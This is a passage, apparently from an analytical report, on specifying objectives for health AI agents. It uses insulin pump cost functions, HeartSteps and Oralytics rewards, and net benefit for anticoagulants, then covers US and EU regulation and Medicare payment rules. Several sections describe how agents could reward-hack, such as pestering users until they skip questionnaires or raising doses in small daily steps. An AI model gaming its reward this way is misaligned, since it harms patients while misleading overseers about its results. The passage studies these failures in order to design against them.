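Overdiagnosis cannot occur in this simulator, because every patient has a disease that is fatal without treatment. To study overdiagnosis, researchers would need virtual people whose diseases start at different times and progress at different speeds, including some that never cause harm. The program could then run each life twice with the same random events, once with the disease detected and once without. If the person never suffers from the disease in the undetected run, the detection was overdiagnosis. The simulation of thyroid tumours by Francis and colleagues already models the growth of individual tumours, but it has no agent that decides whom to test.

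The sensor model would have to include the errors that make screening difficult, such as false alarms that recur in the same person or affect several metrics at once. The agent would need a wider choice of actions, including another reading, an alert, a test, a drug and doing nothing, each with realistic consequences over decades. The virtual people would have to respond as real people do. Most people notified in the Apple Heart Study never returned a usable ECG patch, so a simulator in which everyone followed up would exaggerate both the benefits and the harms of an alert.

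The true reward should count clinical outcomes, and its designers would have to decide how much weight to give each one. At the rates in ARTESiA, giving apixaban to 100 people with device-detected atrial fibrillation (AF) for a year would prevent about 0.46 strokes and cause about 0.77 major bleeds. The treatment does more good than harm only if a major bleed counts for less than 0.6 of a stroke. This weight would not change the behaviour of an agent rewarded for the number of confirmed AF diagnoses, but it could affect whether that behaviour counted as reward hacking. Researchers should therefore report results for a range of weights.

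They would also need more than one reference policy. In South Korea, usual care at the height of the thyroid screening boom included many unnecessary diagnoses. An agent that diagnosed as many people would not be reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because it would do no worse than usual care. Their penalty would also discourage it from doing better. Comparing the agent with a policy of no screening would reveal the harm.

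The simulator should reproduce the results of real trials before anyone trusts its predictions. For atrial fibrillation, it should match the LOOP trial, in which monitoring greatly increased diagnoses without clearly reducing strokes. Many combinations of assumptions would fit that result, so researchers would have to train and test agents under every plausible one. They should recommend an objective only if it does better than usual care under most of these combinations and causes little harm under the rest.

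## How to specify a health agent's objective

Automated insulin pumps already adjust doses in real people based on sensor readings, and several research apps use reinforcement learning to decide when to send a health reminder. The designers of both had to write objectives that would work outside a simulator. They chose similar methods: target ranges, unequal penalties for different errors, limits on each action and a penalty for interrupting people.

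### How an insulin pump chooses a dose

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a program that connects them. In a typical design, the program reads the sensor about every five minutes, predicts how glucose would change over the next few hours under different doses, and picks the best plan. It delivers only the first few minutes of that plan, then starts again with a new reading. A wrong prediction therefore affects one small dose before the program can correct it. Most users still tell the pump when they are about to eat, because a meal raises glucose faster than injected insulin can lower it.

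The program needs a definition of "best". *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification* gives one for a research system that can also deliver glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas* (2022) scores each predicted glucose level as follows when choosing an insulin dose:

cost = 1 × (penalty for missing 108 mg/dL) + 1,000,000 × (penalty below 81) + 50 × (penalty above 180)

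The weight on low glucose is 20,000 times the weight on high glucose. If both penalties grow with the square of the distance from the limit, as the penalty for missing 108 does, a reading of 79 incurs about the same penalty as a reading of 460. Nobody believes these two readings are equally harmful. The weight nearly prohibits low readings, so the program will allow almost any high reading to avoid a predicted low one.

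Much smaller weights can also work. *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017) tested three versions of a controller on simulated patients whose meals and exercise were unusual. Some minor low-glucose episodes occurred when the controller penalized highs and lows equally, and none occurred when it penalized lows two or four times as heavily as highs.

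Other designs replace the single target with a range. In *CHoKI-based MPC for blood glucose regulation in Artificial Pancreas* (2024), the controller can aim for any level from 70 to 140 mg/dL. Its objective doesn't reward lowering a patient's glucose from 130 to 90, which would take more insulin and leave less room for error.

Dose limits guard against giving too much insulin before earlier doses have taken full effect. Injected insulin keeps working for hours, so a program that responded only to the current glucose reading would give a dose when glucose was high and another five minutes later if it was still high. Designers therefore track "insulin on board", the insulin already delivered that has yet to act, and use it to cap the next dose. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines such a cap with heavier penalties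 for low glucose and a penalty tied to the patient's previous dose. Commercial pumps also reduce or stop insulin when they predict low glucose.

### Time in range and what it leaves out

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day during which glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It is a good summary but would be a dangerous objective on its own, because a reading of 45 counts the same as a reading of 185. A program that keeps a patient in range for 72% of the day and below 70 for 1% would score lower than one that achieves 75% in range but 7% below 70, even though the second leaves the patient low for about 100 minutes a day instead of 14. Trials therefore report time below 70 separately.

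The pivotal trial of Control-IQ, a commercial system, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or over with type 1 diabetes to the system or to a pump and sensor without it. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that over six months, time in range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of about 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group. Time with low glucose also fell, so the system did not improve time in range by allowing more lows. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, more than 9,000 users gained a similar amount and kept it for a year, with about 1% of readings below 70 mg/dL. This study had no control group, but its agreement with the trial makes it unlikely that the system works only under close supervision.

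Automated insulin delivery also compares well with injections. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* describes a six-month trial at 32 centres. Among people who began with an HbA1c above 8%, the pump group's HbA1c ended 0.7 percentage points lower than the injection group's. Among people who began at 8% or below, the pump group spent about 70 fewer minutes a day (4.8 percentage points) with glucose below 70 mg/dL. Some people in the injection group had no continuous sensor, so part of the benefit may have come from seeing the readings.

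Outcomes beyond glucose are less clear. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* found that time in range generally increased without more time at low glucose, but severe episodes were too rare to compare. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* pooled ten trials with 786 patients. Time in range improved, but adverse events were more common with the pumps. The data were compatible with odds of severe low glucose anywhere from one-fifth to 21 times those in the control groups.

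Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body has too little insulin, is the most instructive of these outcomes. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* counted seven cases with automated delivery and one in the control groups, and reported a pooled rate ratio of 2.24 (95% range 1.13 to 4.42). That range looks too narrow, since seven cases against one in groups of equal size would ordinarily give a range of about 0.9 to 57. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* found no consistent excess and reports that investigators attributed the cases to failed infusion sets (the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) or to people not using the device as instructed.

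Even if the program does not cause these cases, its objective does not protect against them. When a tube is blocked, glucose rises and the program orders more insulin, which never reaches the patient. Its cost function includes glucose and insulin doses, but not acids in the blood or whether the insulin was delivered. Researchers found these cases only because they counted an outcome that the program was not optimizing.

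Insulin delivery suits an optimizing agent unusually well. The sensor shows the effect of a dose within hours, so errors appear while the agent can still correct them. The agent has one main action, which doctors have studied for a century. Doctors also know well the levels at which high and low glucose become dangerous, so designers knew where to set the limits. An agent that recommends sleep routines or heart tests has none of these advantages, because its actions are varied, their effects may take years to appear, and nobody has established where a sleep score becomes dangerous.

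### HeartSteps: the cost of a reminder

A reminder is far less dangerous than a dose of insulin, but people who receive too many eventually start to ignore them. HeartSteps is an app that suggests short walks and breaks from sitting. In its first trial, 44 adults used it for six weeks, and up to five times a day the app chose at random whether to send a suggestion. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports that a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next 30 minutes by 14%, or 35 steps, a difference that chance could explain. At three suggestions a day, this comes to about 105 steps, compared with the 1,312 that people typically gain from a tracker. Even 105 may be too high, because someone who walks after a suggestion might skip a walk later, which a 30-minute count would miss.

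The second version used reinforcement learning. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), it ran for 90 days in people with mildly raised blood pressure. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) gives its reward:

reward = log(steps in the next 30 minutes) + estimated value of what follows

The second term allows for the chance that a suggestion now makes later ones less effective. Without it, the agent would send a suggestion whenever it expected even a few extra steps. The designers estimated this term from the first trial, because each new user would supply too little data to learn it from scratch. The users in that trial were healthy, so the estimate may have been wrong for people with raised blood pressure.

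The team has since changed the objective. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho et al., 2026) describes the algorithm for ADAPT, a nine-month trial scheduled to begin in autumn 2026. People who enjoy activity are more likely to continue, so the algorithm's objective is how they feel about being active, measured each week with a 12-item questionnaire. The agent makes 12 decisions for every weekly score, so it also uses step counts and daily answers to work out which decisions helped.

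An objective based on questionnaires is vulnerable to reward hacking. If developers averaged only the completed questionnaires, an agent could raise its score by annoying dissatisfied users until they stopped answering. The ADAPT algorithm instead estimates the missing scores and treats a skipped questionnaire as a sign that the person finds the app burdensome. Sending too many questionnaires can also cause that burden. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) uses simulations, built from the data of 42 HeartSteps participants, in which both notifications and surveys reduce engagement. An agent that could choose when to send a survey did worse at first than one that never sent any, but its score later grew faster.

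### The reward in Oralytics

Oralytics uses a toothbrush with sensors and an app that can send a prompt before each of two daily brushing times. Its designers published the complete reward in Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*:

brushing quality = the smaller of (seconds brushed − seconds with too much pressure) and 180

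reward = brushing quality − message cost

The cap removes any reward for brushing longer than three minutes. The message cost is zero when the app sends nothing. When it sends a prompt, the cost has two possible parts:

- ξ₁ applies if the user's recent brushing quality averages more than 111 seconds and the app has sent prompts on more than about 50% of recent occasions.
- ξ₂ applies if the app has sent prompts on more than about 80% of recent occasions, however well the user brushes.

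Dental and behavioural experts chose the thresholds, and the team set ξ₁ and ξ₂ by testing different values in a simulator. Suppose both are 20 seconds. A good brusher who has received prompts on 60% of recent occasions would brush for 110 seconds without a prompt and 118 with one. Sending the prompt gives a reward of 118 − 20 = 98, which is less than 110, so the agent should not send it. A poor brusher who has received prompts equally often would brush for 40 seconds without a prompt and 48 with one. No penalty applies, so the agent should send the prompt. If the poor brusher had received prompts on more than 80% of recent occasions, the reward for sending another would be 48 − 20 = 28, which is less than 40, so the agent should pause.

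The penalty for sending messages is only there to help the algorithm learn. The designers judged their candidate rewards by brushing quality alone, so an agent could not earn a good evaluation just by avoiding the penalty. Brushing quality is still a proxy, because it doesn't measure tooth decay or gum disease.

The first trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, analysed 72 of them. They tested whether the algorithm had learned anything real by rerunning the trial 500 times in a simulator where prompts had no effect in the situation being tested. The algorithm had learned that evening prompts helped people who brushed badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before.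 It had also learned that morning prompts did not help people who already brushed well and used the app. A third apparent lesson also appeared in the simulations, so it was probably due to chance. They left the main question, whether prompts improved brushing overall, to a later analysis.

Later work on the same data found that prompts often arrived too late, a problem that no reward formula would have revealed. The app timed prompts using the routines users had reported before the trial. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, found that in 47.6% of half-days with both a prompt and a brushing session, the user had brushed before the prompt arrived. They now predict each person's brushing time and judge the predictions by how often brushing follows within a set number of hours. Among the first 20 people in a new trial, the share of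 scheduled times followed by brushing within three hours rose from 49% to 59%. The share followed by brushing within one hour was 19%, compared with 26% under the old method, although that difference was not statistically significant. Success on this measure depends on the window the developers choose, and it doesn't show that anyone brushed better.

The new trial should be more informative. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, a copy of the trial's registration, lists 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. All participants receive the toothbrush, and only one group also receives the coaching.

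### Ranges, limits and defaults

These systems suggest several rules for writing objectives, each of which prevents some failures and leaves others.

A target range removes the reward for extreme readings. If an agent gains nothing by lowering resting heart rate below 75, it has no reason to give a heart-slowing drug to someone who already rests at 65. But it could still give the drug to someone who rests at 80, since a range doesn't restrict how the agent lowers the reading. The range may also be wrong. In the NICE-SUGAR trial of intensive care patients, more patients died in the group assigned the tighter of two target ranges for blood glucose.

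Hard limits block any single action that no plausible reading could justify, even if the objective recommends it. For insulin, the limit is a cap on the next dose. In Oralytics and in MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use, developers set minimum and maximum numbers of prompts. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither algorithm broke these limits. Hard limits don't prevent harm that builds up from permitted actions. They can also shift a problem elsewhere. For example, an agent with a cap on referrals might send more alerts urging people to book their own appointments.

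An agent also needs a default for when it is uncertain or its software fails. For an agent that monitors healthy people, the default should usually be to do nothing, so that every alert or test requires a good reason. This default would correct the rubrics that gave the lowest mark to an answer without a recommendation. The drawback is that the agent will miss some disease, because some weak signals are real.

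The right default for when an agent can't choose an action depends on the treatment. When the MiWaves software failed to choose, the app sent a prompt with a probability of 50%. Such a default is harmless for messages but would be reckless for drugs. In type 1 diabetes, stopping insulin for an hour can prevent dangerously low blood sugar, but stopping it for a day or two can kill the patient. The sensible default for a pump that has lost its sensor is therefore the steady dose set by the patient's doctor.

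Keeping an agent close to usual care protects against unfamiliar shortcuts, and in the insulin simulations it limited the damage from a bad proxy. But it also preserves the flaws in usual care, as it would have in South Korea during the thyroid boom. Developers must also decide what the agent should stay close to. If they penalize only large changes from yesterday's dose, an agent can raise the dose by 5% a day and double it in about two weeks without being penalized. Penalizing distance from a fixed baseline prevents this drift but makes the agent slower to adapt when the patient's needs change.

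Finally, developers should keep some outcome measures out of the objective and use them only to check the agent. For a sleep coach, these might be daytime tiredness and traffic accidents. For insulin pumps, they include ketoacidosis. If the agent's score rises while these measures get worse, its developers have evidence of reward hacking. The check is weak for rare or slow outcomes, and it becomes less reliable as developers use it to choose between versions. A company that tests 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best tiredness results has made tiredness part of the objective.

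### Net benefit

None of these rules weighs the good an action does against the harm. Medical statisticians do this with net benefit, which puts both on one scale. The usual formula for a test or prediction model, as given in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, is:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of people the model correctly flags, FP is the number it wrongly flags, and n is the total number it assesses. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, p is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a threshold of 5% means leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating someone needlessly.

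Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a disease and p is 20%. An agent flags 100 people, 30 of them correctly. Each false positive cancels a quarter of a correct flag, so the net benefit per 1,000 people is 30 − 70 × 0.25 = 12.5. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* recommends comparing net benefit with that of two simple policies. Treating nobody scores zero and treating everybody scores 50 − 950 × 0.25 = −187.5, so the agent beats both.

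This formula penalizes false alarms but not overdiagnosis, because an overdiagnosed person has the disease and counts as a correct flag. If 15 of the 30 would never have come to harm, they should be counted as false positives. The net benefit then becomes 15 − 85 × 0.25 = −6.25, which is worse than treating nobody. The true figure could be lower still, since doctors can soon reassure someone with a false positive but may treat an overdiagnosed person for life.

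A health agent's objective should therefore count clinical outcomes instead of diagnoses:

net benefit = weighted outcomes prevented − weighted harms of treatment − weighted harms of alerts and tests

The agent cannot wait years to see whether it prevented strokes, so its objective has to use effects that researchers have estimated in trials. Developers can leave users' actual outcomes out of the objective and use them to check whether those estimates hold for these users.

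### Deciding on an anticoagulant

At the rates in the ARTESiA trial, giving the anticoagulant apixaban to 100 people with device-detected atrial fibrillation (AF) for a year prevents about 0.46 strokes and causes about 0.77 major bleeds. If a stroke counts as 1 and a major bleed as w, the net benefit is 0.46 − 0.77w, which is zero at a break-even weight of about 0.6.

| Weight of a major bleed (a stroke = 1) | Net benefit per 100 people a year, in strokes |
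|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.27 |
| 0.5 | +0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.31 |

Many people would probably rate a disabling stroke as much worse than a bleed that a hospital can stop, which favours treatment. But a bleed into the brain can be as bad as a stroke caused by a clot.

The break-even weight is uncertain. *Cost-effectiveness of apixaban vs. aspirin for the reduction of thrombo-embolism* gives a 37% reduction in strokes, with a 95% range from 12% to 55%. With bleeding unchanged, treatment breaks even at a weight of 0.2 if the reduction is 12% and 0.9 if it is 55%. The bleeding rates also cover only people who were still taking their assigned drug, while the stroke rates include people who had stopped. Measuring both in the same people would probably raise the break-even weight above 0.6.

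The other treatment trial, NOAH-AFNET 6, is less favourable. With treatment, there were about 0.2 fewer strokes and 1.1 more bleeds per 100 people a year, although the stroke difference could be due to chance. At those rates, treatment would break even if a bleed were weighted at only 0.18 of a stroke.

An agent can do better by basing treatment on each person's risk of stroke. If apixaban prevents 37% of strokes and causes the same number of bleeds per 100 people at every level of stroke risk, then at a bleed weight of 0.5, treatment is worthwhile once a person's untreated risk of stroke exceeds about 1% a year. The next table compares two invented groups of 100 people with device-detected AF.

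| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes a year without treatment | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Strokes prevented | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Major bleeds caused | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Net benefit (bleed weight 0.5) | −0.16 | +0.54 |
| Score for AF cases found and treated | 100 | 100 |

An agent rewarded for each AF case it finds and treats would treat both groups, because it would earn one point per patient and lose none when a patient bled. The net-benefit agent would recommend the drug only to the higher-risk group.

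Results from ARTESiA give some support for this. Apixaban reduced strokes by 3.95 percentage points among patients who scored above 4 on CHA₂DS₂-VASc, which adds points for age, earlier strokes, high blood pressure and other risk factors. If that is the reduction over the trial's average follow-up of 3.5 years, it comes to about 1.1 fewer strokes per 100 people a year. If these patients had the trial's average increase in bleeding, treatment would be worthwhile even if a bleed were as bad as a stroke. However, bleeding is probably more common among them too, since they are older and sicker.

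The objective must also subtract the harm of alerts and tests. In EQUAL, the Dutch trial of the Apple Watch, watches led to 7.3 extra AF diagnoses per 100 wearers. If doctors treated all of those people, with ARTESiA's average effects and a bleed weight of 0.5, the net benefit would be equivalent to preventing one stroke a year for every 18,000 wearers. False alarms, follow-up tests and worry would outweigh that benefit if their average yearly harm per wearer exceeded 1/18,000 of the harm of a stroke. Alerting only people at high risk of stroke would raise the benefit of each diagnosis and spare everyone else the alarms.

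### When nobody has measured the effects

One objection to net benefit is that the numbers it requires are usually unavailable. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* states that the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Researchers also have not measured how most of what a health agent might recommend affects clinical outcomes. ARTESiA's figures come from people with pacemakers and similar implants, and may not hold for people whose watch detected their AF.

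A simpler objective still needs these values. An agent rewarded only for the number of atrial fibrillation cases treated implicitly gives major bleeds a weight of zero. Writing the weights down at least lets doctors and patients dispute them.

Developers often don't need an exact weight. They can calculate net benefit over a range of plausible values and see whether the decision changes. Treatment is worthwhile at any bleed weight below 1.2 for the invented higher-risk group and below 0.29 for the lower-risk group, so people who disagree about the weight can still agree on the treatment. When the weight is near the limit, the agent can ask the patient. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. For example, someone who has watched a parent live with a stroke may accept more bleeding risk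 than someone who has nearly died of a bleed.

Missing effect sizes are a harder problem. An agent that compares many actions will tend to pick ones with overestimated benefits, just as the best-scoring bedtime routine scored well partly by luck. Developers can reduce this error by using a cautious estimate, such as the lower end of the range for benefits. For apixaban, they would assume a 12% reduction in strokes instead of 37%. At a bleed weight of 0.5, the agent would then treat only people with a yearly stroke risk above about 3%, and some people below that level would have strokes that the drug could have prevented.

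The agent can help measure the effects of low-burden, reversible actions by partly randomizing when it takes them. HeartSteps never lets the probability of sending a suggestion reach 0 or 1, and ADAPT's design keeps it between 10% and 90%. Because chance helps decide whether each suggestion is sent, researchers can compare what happens with and without one, though the user occasionally gets a badly timed message. The same method would suit bedtime advice, with daytime tiredness as the outcome. Anticoagulants are unsuitable because they can cause a fatal bleed and their benefits take thousands of patients and several years to detect. Until a trial has measured the effects of such a treatment in people like the agent's users, the agent has no sound basis for recommending it from sensor data alone.

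## Who checks the agent: regulation, payment and clinical review

In the United States, a company can release many kinds of health agents without running such a trial. The evidence it must provide depends mainly on whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the product as a medical device. The FDA's decision often depends more on what the company says the measurement is for than on what the sensor measures.

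### Where wellness ends and medicine begins

*General Wellness* (2026), the FDA's current non-binding guidance, dated 6 January, states that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products that have only wellness uses. Companies need no permission to sell them, and the FDA does not enforce its rules on manufacturing quality or injury reporting for these products. The guidance adds that inclusion under this policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

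A company can market a wellness product as a way to improve sleep or fitness. It can also link a healthy habit to a disease in cautious wording, for example by saying that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. It cannot claim that the product diagnoses, monitors or treats the disease. The FDA accepts even estimates of blood pressure and blood glucose as wellness features if the sensor does not pierce the skin and the company makes no medical claim. The company must validate any value that looks like one doctors use, but its own tests can be enough.

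| | Wellness product | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | A wrist estimate shown beside sleep and recovery | A reading meant for diagnosis or monitoring |
| Glucose | An estimate from an optical sensor | A continuous glucose monitor |
| Alert | Seeing a professional may be helpful | Possible hypertension |
| Evidence before sale | The company's own validation | Usually FDA clearance or approval |
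| Reporting injuries to the FDA | Not enforced | Required |

A wellness app may suggest seeing a health professional only if it doesn't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or give a clinical threshold. This gives developers a reason to keep alerts vague. Apple's watch alerts mention hypertension, so they needed clearance, and anyone can use the published sensitivity and specificity to work out how often an alert is right. A vaguer alert with no published error rate could send the same person to the same doctor, who would not know what the software had detected.

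The FDA's definition of low risk also excludes products that pierce the skin, sit inside the body or use a technology that could injure someone, such as a laser. A glucose sensor with microneedles therefore doesn't qualify, even if the company markets it only for nutrition and warns people with diabetes not to use it. These criteria cover injuries from the device, but most of the harm in the screening studies came from the tests and treatments that followed a result.

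### The WHOOP letter

Six months earlier, the FDA had treated a blood pressure estimate as risky in itself. WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, sold a feature that estimated wearers' blood pressure every day and argued that it was a wellness product. The FDA disagreed in a warning letter of 14 July 2025, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It reasoned that a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, regardless of WHOOP's disclaimers. The FDA also had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

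The FDA also argued that the feature would not be low risk even if it were a wellness product. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone with hypertension, and their doctor might then dismiss a high reading in the clinic as nerves. The resulting delay in treatment could lead to a stroke or kidney failure. The letter also mentions falsely high readings, but not overdiagnosis.

WHOOP defended the feature's accuracy. According to SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*, the company had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings. The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026 with a letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*. The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules for the modified feature, citing changes to the product and its labelling and the new wellness guidance. The letter does not describe the changes or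 cite any new evidence about accuracy or health, and a falsely low estimate could still delay treatment.

The government had meanwhile become keener on wearables, and health secretary Robert F. Kennedy told a congressional committee in June 2025 that he would like all Americans to use them (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). The FDA did not ask for public comment before it relaxed its guidance on wellness products and on software that advises doctors. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size. In favor of relaxing the rules, critics of the earlier software guidance had argued that it imposed conditions without a clear basis in law and held back useful products, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

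### Software that advises doctors

A health agent may also pass its findings to a doctor. Under US law, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a laboratory result.
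3. It supports a professional's judgement and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

Continuous biosensor data generally fails the first condition. The FDA counts one laboratory glucose result as medical information, but it treats a series of readings from a glucose sensor as a pattern. Software that checks those readings every 30 minutes and warns a doctor about low glucose is therefore a device. An AI that interprets weeks of ring data for a prescribing doctor would probably be a device too, while an AI that summarizes laboratory results and symptoms might not be. One exception is software that uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up options, including a chest scan. The FDA would not regulate it if the doctor can see how it reached those suggestions.

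Software that gives medical recommendations to patients is also a medical device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of it. A health agent that tells its user how to treat a disease is therefore a medical device, while one that recommends an earlier bedtime can count as a wellness product.

Even a company selling a regulated medical device may not have to show that it improves anyone's health. For many devices, clearance requires evidence that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Apple compared its hypertension alerts with cuff readings rather than measuring whether the alerts prevented strokes. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026, although it still lists the international document of the same name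 among the policies it intends to follow.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, as adopted in 2017, makes a similar distinction. Software for lifestyle and well-being is not a device, but software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls at least into the second-lowest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must also evaluate the clinical evidence and keep collecting data after release. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires human oversight, including measures against relying too heavily on automated advice. Neither law generally requires a randomized trial that counts strokes or deaths.

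### What Medicare's ACCESS programme pays for

Once a company is allowed to sell a health agent, the company's income can become part of the agent's objective. Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or over, began a ten-year test of paying for results in July 2026. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Participating companies can earn a fixed yearly amount for each patient, but they receive all of it only if enough patients reach their targets.

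| Patients | Results that count | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of high cholesterol, excess weight and prediabetes | Blood pressure, LDL cholesterol, weight, HbA1c | Surrogates |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or diseased arteries | The same four | Surrogates |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | Questionnaires on pain and function | Clinical outcomes |
| Depression or anxiety | Questionnaires on symptoms | Clinical outcomes |

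None of these groups has a target for strokes, heart attacks or deaths. The surrogates also differ in quality. The drug trials supported lowering LDL and, in many patients, blood pressure, but ACCORD's low HbA1c target increased deaths, so the levels CMS chooses for its targets matter a great deal. Its example for blood pressure is a 10 mm Hg fall in systolic pressure or a final reading below 130/80. CMS left the other targets for later publication.

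CMS withholds half of the yearly payment until the results are in. In the first year, the formula is:

share of full payment = share of patients who meet all their targets / 50%

The company earns between 50% and 100% of the full payment. Suppose each patient has four targets and an independent 80% chance of meeting each one. Only 41% of patients would meet all four, and the company would earn 82% of that payment.

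### The case for paying on results

Medicare usually pays for activities such as visits and tests, which are also poor proxies for health. A company that earns money from each appointment has little reason to send a text message that could make the next one unnecessary. CMS (2025) argues that paying for results frees companies to use whatever care suits the patient. Two of the four groups are judged on how patients feel, which would be an improvement over counting appointments.

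The payment formula still has gaps. A patient whose systolic pressure falls from 160 to 151 does not count as a success, but one whose pressure falls from 132 to 129 does, if their diastolic pressure is also below 80. The first patient probably benefits more. The formula also credits the company with the drop that tends to follow an unusually high first reading, even without treatment.

Medicare pays for drugs separately, so adding a third blood pressure drug can raise a company's income without raising its drug costs, even if the patient starts to faint. Companies also gain from mild diagnoses under the formula. Someone with slightly raised blood pressure who would never have come to harm brings in the same payment as a sicker patient in the same group, and reaches the target more easily.

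Another rule could discourage useful tests. To avoid paying twice, CMS reduces payment if more than 10% of a company's patients receive certain services for the same condition elsewhere. These services include 24-hour blood pressure monitoring, which doctors use to check whether someone really has hypertension.

CMS has several safeguards. Each blood pressure result must be the average of at least three readings from a validated upper-arm cuff that transmits them automatically, although patients may report their own weight. CMS excludes frail patients aged 81 or over, checks for overtreatment and can remove companies that persistently overtreat. It sets a numerical threshold for too little success (50%) but not for overtreatment.

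Counsel Health is joining this programme with Oura as a partner and will treat eligible patients at no out-of-pocket cost. Under the cuff rule, a ring's estimate cannot earn a blood pressure payment. The ring could still affect income by prompting wearers to seek a diagnosis that qualifies them for the programme.

### What Danish doctors see

The doctors who receive patients after an alert often work for neither the device maker nor the AI company. Green and colleagues drew on interviews conducted with 43 Danish general practitioners between 2020 and 2025. One described several patients who came in because their watches had signalled atrial fibrillation. The doctor could not enter the watch's finding in the records system. The doctor recorded an ECG that showed nothing and sent the patients to a cardiologist for several days of monitoring.

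The doctor who spoke of "unauthorized screening" objected that patients arrived with a possible diagnosis from a test that no doctor had ordered. If further tests confirm AF, Danish guidelines tell doctors to offer blood thinners, but the doctors doubted that all of these patients would benefit. Others said that watch data mostly gave patients new worries and could take time away from more important problems.

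Some of the doctors still found home readings from wearables useful for adjusting drugs in patients with a chronic disease, or for seeing what happened when a patient had symptoms. The researchers recruited the doctors through professional organizations and personal contacts, so the interviews show what kinds of problem occur but not how often.

Green and colleagues argue that when companies sell a screening tool first and gather evidence afterwards, public health systems pay for the follow-up tests and for the trials of whether screening helps. The researchers want companies to prove a health benefit before release. They also say the watches are not approved as medical devices, which is inaccurate for the United States, where the FDA authorized Apple's irregular-rhythm notifications in 2018. Correcting this error strengthens their argument, because it shows that the FDA can authorize a feature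 before anyone knows whether it prevents strokes.

Manufacturers have a reasonable case for large studies in everyday use. These studies can enrol hundreds of thousands of people, including many who would never visit a research clinic, and they test the device as people normally wear it. A watch also records at home and at night, so it can catch intermittent problems that a doctor's brief measurement would miss. Banning a useful feature until an outcome trial finishes could delay it for years.

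A large study can have a control group, as Heartline does, unlike the Apple Heart Study. A company could release a feature to some users immediately and to others later, and learn about its effects without keeping it off the market.

### Clinician approval and confirmatory tests

Requiring a clinician to approve every test or drug should catch obvious mistakes, such as a drug that conflicts with one the patient already takes. Counsel's doctors have this role in the Oura app. But clinician approval gives little protection against a bad proxy. The doctors in CAST chose every patient's drug, but they relied on the same marker that an agent would have used. A clinician also cannot recognize overdiagnosis in a single patient, because the diagnosis is correct.

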